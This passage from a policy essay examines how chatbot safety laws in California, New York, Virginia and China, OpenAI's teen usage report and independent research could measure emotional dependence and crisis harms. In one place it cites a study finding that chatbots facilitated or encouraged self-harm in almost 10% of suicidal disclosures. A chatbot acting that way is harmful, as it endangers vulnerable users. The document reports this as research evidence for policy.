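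The count of referrals could also make a careless operator look safe. JCOTS cites a study in which researchers simulated adolescent health crises on 25 chatbots. General assistants referred the user to a specific resource 73.3% of the time, and companion chatbots did so 11.1% of the time. With equal numbers of users in crisis, operators of companion chatbots would report far fewer referrals, even though just as many users needed help.

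### Adam's Law

In September 2026 California enacted a second law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), leaves SB 243's annual count unchanged. From July 2027, operators that allow children to use their chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and must give third parties a way to report incidents. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

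Independent auditors will report whether the operator has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law. An operator could pass the audit without knowing how many children had become dependent. The public may learn little from the audits, because the attorney general can request a report only for cause and must keep it confidential. The April version of the bill would have required an annual public report on the audits, at "major" yearly cost to the state, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The official digest of the final law mentions no such report.

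Adam's Law could still produce useful evidence by accident. By default, it limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent with a linked account can change those limits. Researchers could study the limits in the same way as Character.AI's ban on under-18s. They could also compare California with a state that has no limits, provided operators don't apply California's rules everywhere.

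Such a study would have to identify the teenagers who exceed two hours a day before the limits take effect, using device records or the operators' logs. Suppose that 5% of 17-year-olds would otherwise exceed two hours, and that the limit makes them 0.2 SD less lonely. The average effect across all 17-year-olds would be only 0.01 SD, and detecting it would take about 157,000 people per group. If the study included only teenagers who had already exceeded two hours, about 390 per group would be enough.

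### New York, Washington and Beijing

New York passed the first chatbot-specific rules in 2025, requiring operators of AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm. As JCOTS describes them, the rules do not require operators to publish figures. In 2026 the state also enacted a ban on companions for minors on social media platforms, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*.

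Several other states, including Colorado, Oregon and Washington, modelled their proposals on SB 243. Common provisions include annual reports on safety metrics and adverse incidents. If each state defines an incident differently, nobody will be able to combine their totals. Exemptions create another problem. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape the rules to exempt some of their key products. If distressed users moved from a covered product to an exempt one, the reported totals would fall without those users being any safer.

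Many of the laws focus on minors, partly because a White House order discouraging burdensome state AI laws made an exception for child safety. But child safety audits do not help vulnerable adults, such as an isolated 75-year-old widower.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can demand information that these state reports leave out. In September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and SpaceXAI, asking what they had done to evaluate their chatbots' safety as companions and to limit harm to children. JCOTS's August 2026 account of the inquiry includes no findings, and outside researchers can't use the companies' answers until the FTC publishes something from them.

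In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on human-like AI that would require providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene in extreme cases. This is closer to what regulators should require than a count of referrals. But a provider could meet such a duty by timing how long people use its chatbot, which would flag Marta, the translator who uses one for five hours a day without any sign of dependence.

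### OpenAI's report on teenagers

The main figure in OpenAI's October 2026 report on teenage users is an average of under 15 minutes a day. Outsiders can roughly check this against phone tracking and donated histories, and it is consistent with the average of 2.37 minutes in the device study described earlier.

The average also depends on which accounts it includes. It may leave out teenagers whom ChatGPT misclassifies as adults, and it may cover every account or only those active that day. If half of the accounts are active on a given day, an average of 14 minutes across all accounts means 28 minutes per active account.

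Geo News reports that under 2% of teenagers have sessions of more than three hours. That figure doesn't show how many pass the one-hour and two-hour limits that California will impose. Publishing the share above each limit, before and after July 2027, would be more useful than another average.

OpenAI also reported that teenagers with access to the teen version sent more messages about education, according to 凤凰网. The version launched on 18 August, so if the comparison is with earlier weeks, the start of the school year could explain the increase. The figures in these news accounts don't cover loneliness, contact with other people or what happened after a crisis.

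### Virginia's proposals and the objections

JCOTS wrote its August 2026 study after Virginia's legislature referred two chatbot bills to it. One of them, SB 796, would have required operators to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and reduce the risk to them. It would also have given operators 15 days to report any known death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency linked to the chatbot. Because this duty covered only known cases, a company that never looked for them would have had nothing to report.

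The study recommends new legislation with several sources of information:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would file an assessment of emotional and relational risks with Virginia's behavioural health department, which would develop guidance with industry and independent academics.
- **Incident reports.** These would cover crisis referrals, the conditions in which they occurred, and inappropriate replies to people in crisis.
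- **Complaint data.** Companies would submit an annual report on complaints from users.
- **Local mental health services.** The department would collect data on crises associated with digital harms from Virginia's community services boards.

The last proposal is the most valuable for measuring crisis outcomes, because the information wouldn't come from the companies. As with the hospital studies, it would work best if staff asked every patient the same questions about chatbot use. JCOTS also proposes reviewing the quality of all this information after a year, which would let the state fix bad definitions.

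Privacy is a serious objection to detailed incident reports. A report of a 15-year-old's suicide attempt in a small county could identify the child even without a name. The state could publish totals for larger areas and let approved researchers see the details under supervision. Checking ages creates a privacy problem too, since it may require companies to collect more data about minors.

The cost of oversight is a stronger objection to reporting duties. JCOTS says Virginia has no designated agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law, and that attorneys general are often short of resources. Reports won't protect anyone if nobody has time to read them, so a state with a small budget would do better to require five well-defined numbers and check them than to collect long documents.

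Companies also have an interest in protecting trade secrets. JCOTS describes how technology companies guard their data and products, leaving governments and researchers to gather evidence slowly by other means. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a classifier's exact rules could help people evade it. But user totals, error rates and the share of people who exceed a time limit reveal very little about how a system works. A company that considers its user numbers sensitive could publish a range and give the regulator the exact figure.

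### Routes for independent research

Even a good annual report would cover only what the company chose or had to measure. Independent researchers can investigate their own questions in three main ways.

| Route | Best use | Main weakness | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data donation | Comparing chats with answers about dependence | Donors differ from other users | Exports that include model version and settings |
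| Secure access | Linking logs to health records to study crises | Depends on the company's permission | A legal right for approved researchers |
| Funded trials | Testing whether a chatbot displaces human contact | Too small for rare events | Money that developers don't control |

Data donation can provide detailed information about a few people. JCOTS describes a study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm after extended chatbot use. When they disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10%. California's count would not include any of this information. But the researchers selected people who reported harm, so these percentages don't apply to users in general.

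With secure access, researchers analyze a company's data inside a protected system and take away only totals. An independent body approves the questions and checks that the results identify nobody. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to some data from very large online platforms and search engines, but it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot qualifies as one of these. A similar right for large chatbots would stop companies from choosing which questions researchers may ask.

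Trials need public or charitable money, and ideally a company willing to assign features at random. The SAFE BOTs Act, a bill before the US Congress, would instead fund a four-year observational study of chatbots and minors' mental health. It would also stop states from passing laws on the same matters, so it could block new state reporting rules years before the study had any results.

### When the logs are for sale

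All of these routes except outside testing and some trials require someone to store intimate conversations, and whoever stores them may go out of business. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI announced that user data will transfer with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

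An adult who told a Character.AI companion about an affair or a suicide attempt chose to trust one company with that information, but another may end up holding it. Adam's Law will prohibit operators from selling personal information that they gather from children through a chatbot. It will also require an operator to preserve the relevant records for at least three years if it has alerted a parent to an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. These sensitive records could help reviewers understand a death, but they would do great damage if the wrong people obtained them.

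Deleting most raw text after a fixed period and keeping only labels, times and totals is better than deleting everything quickly, which would protect users but make long studies impossible. A university or public archive could store the full conversations of people who agree to long-term research, under a contract that forbids any sale. The company's creditors would then have no claim on those conversations.
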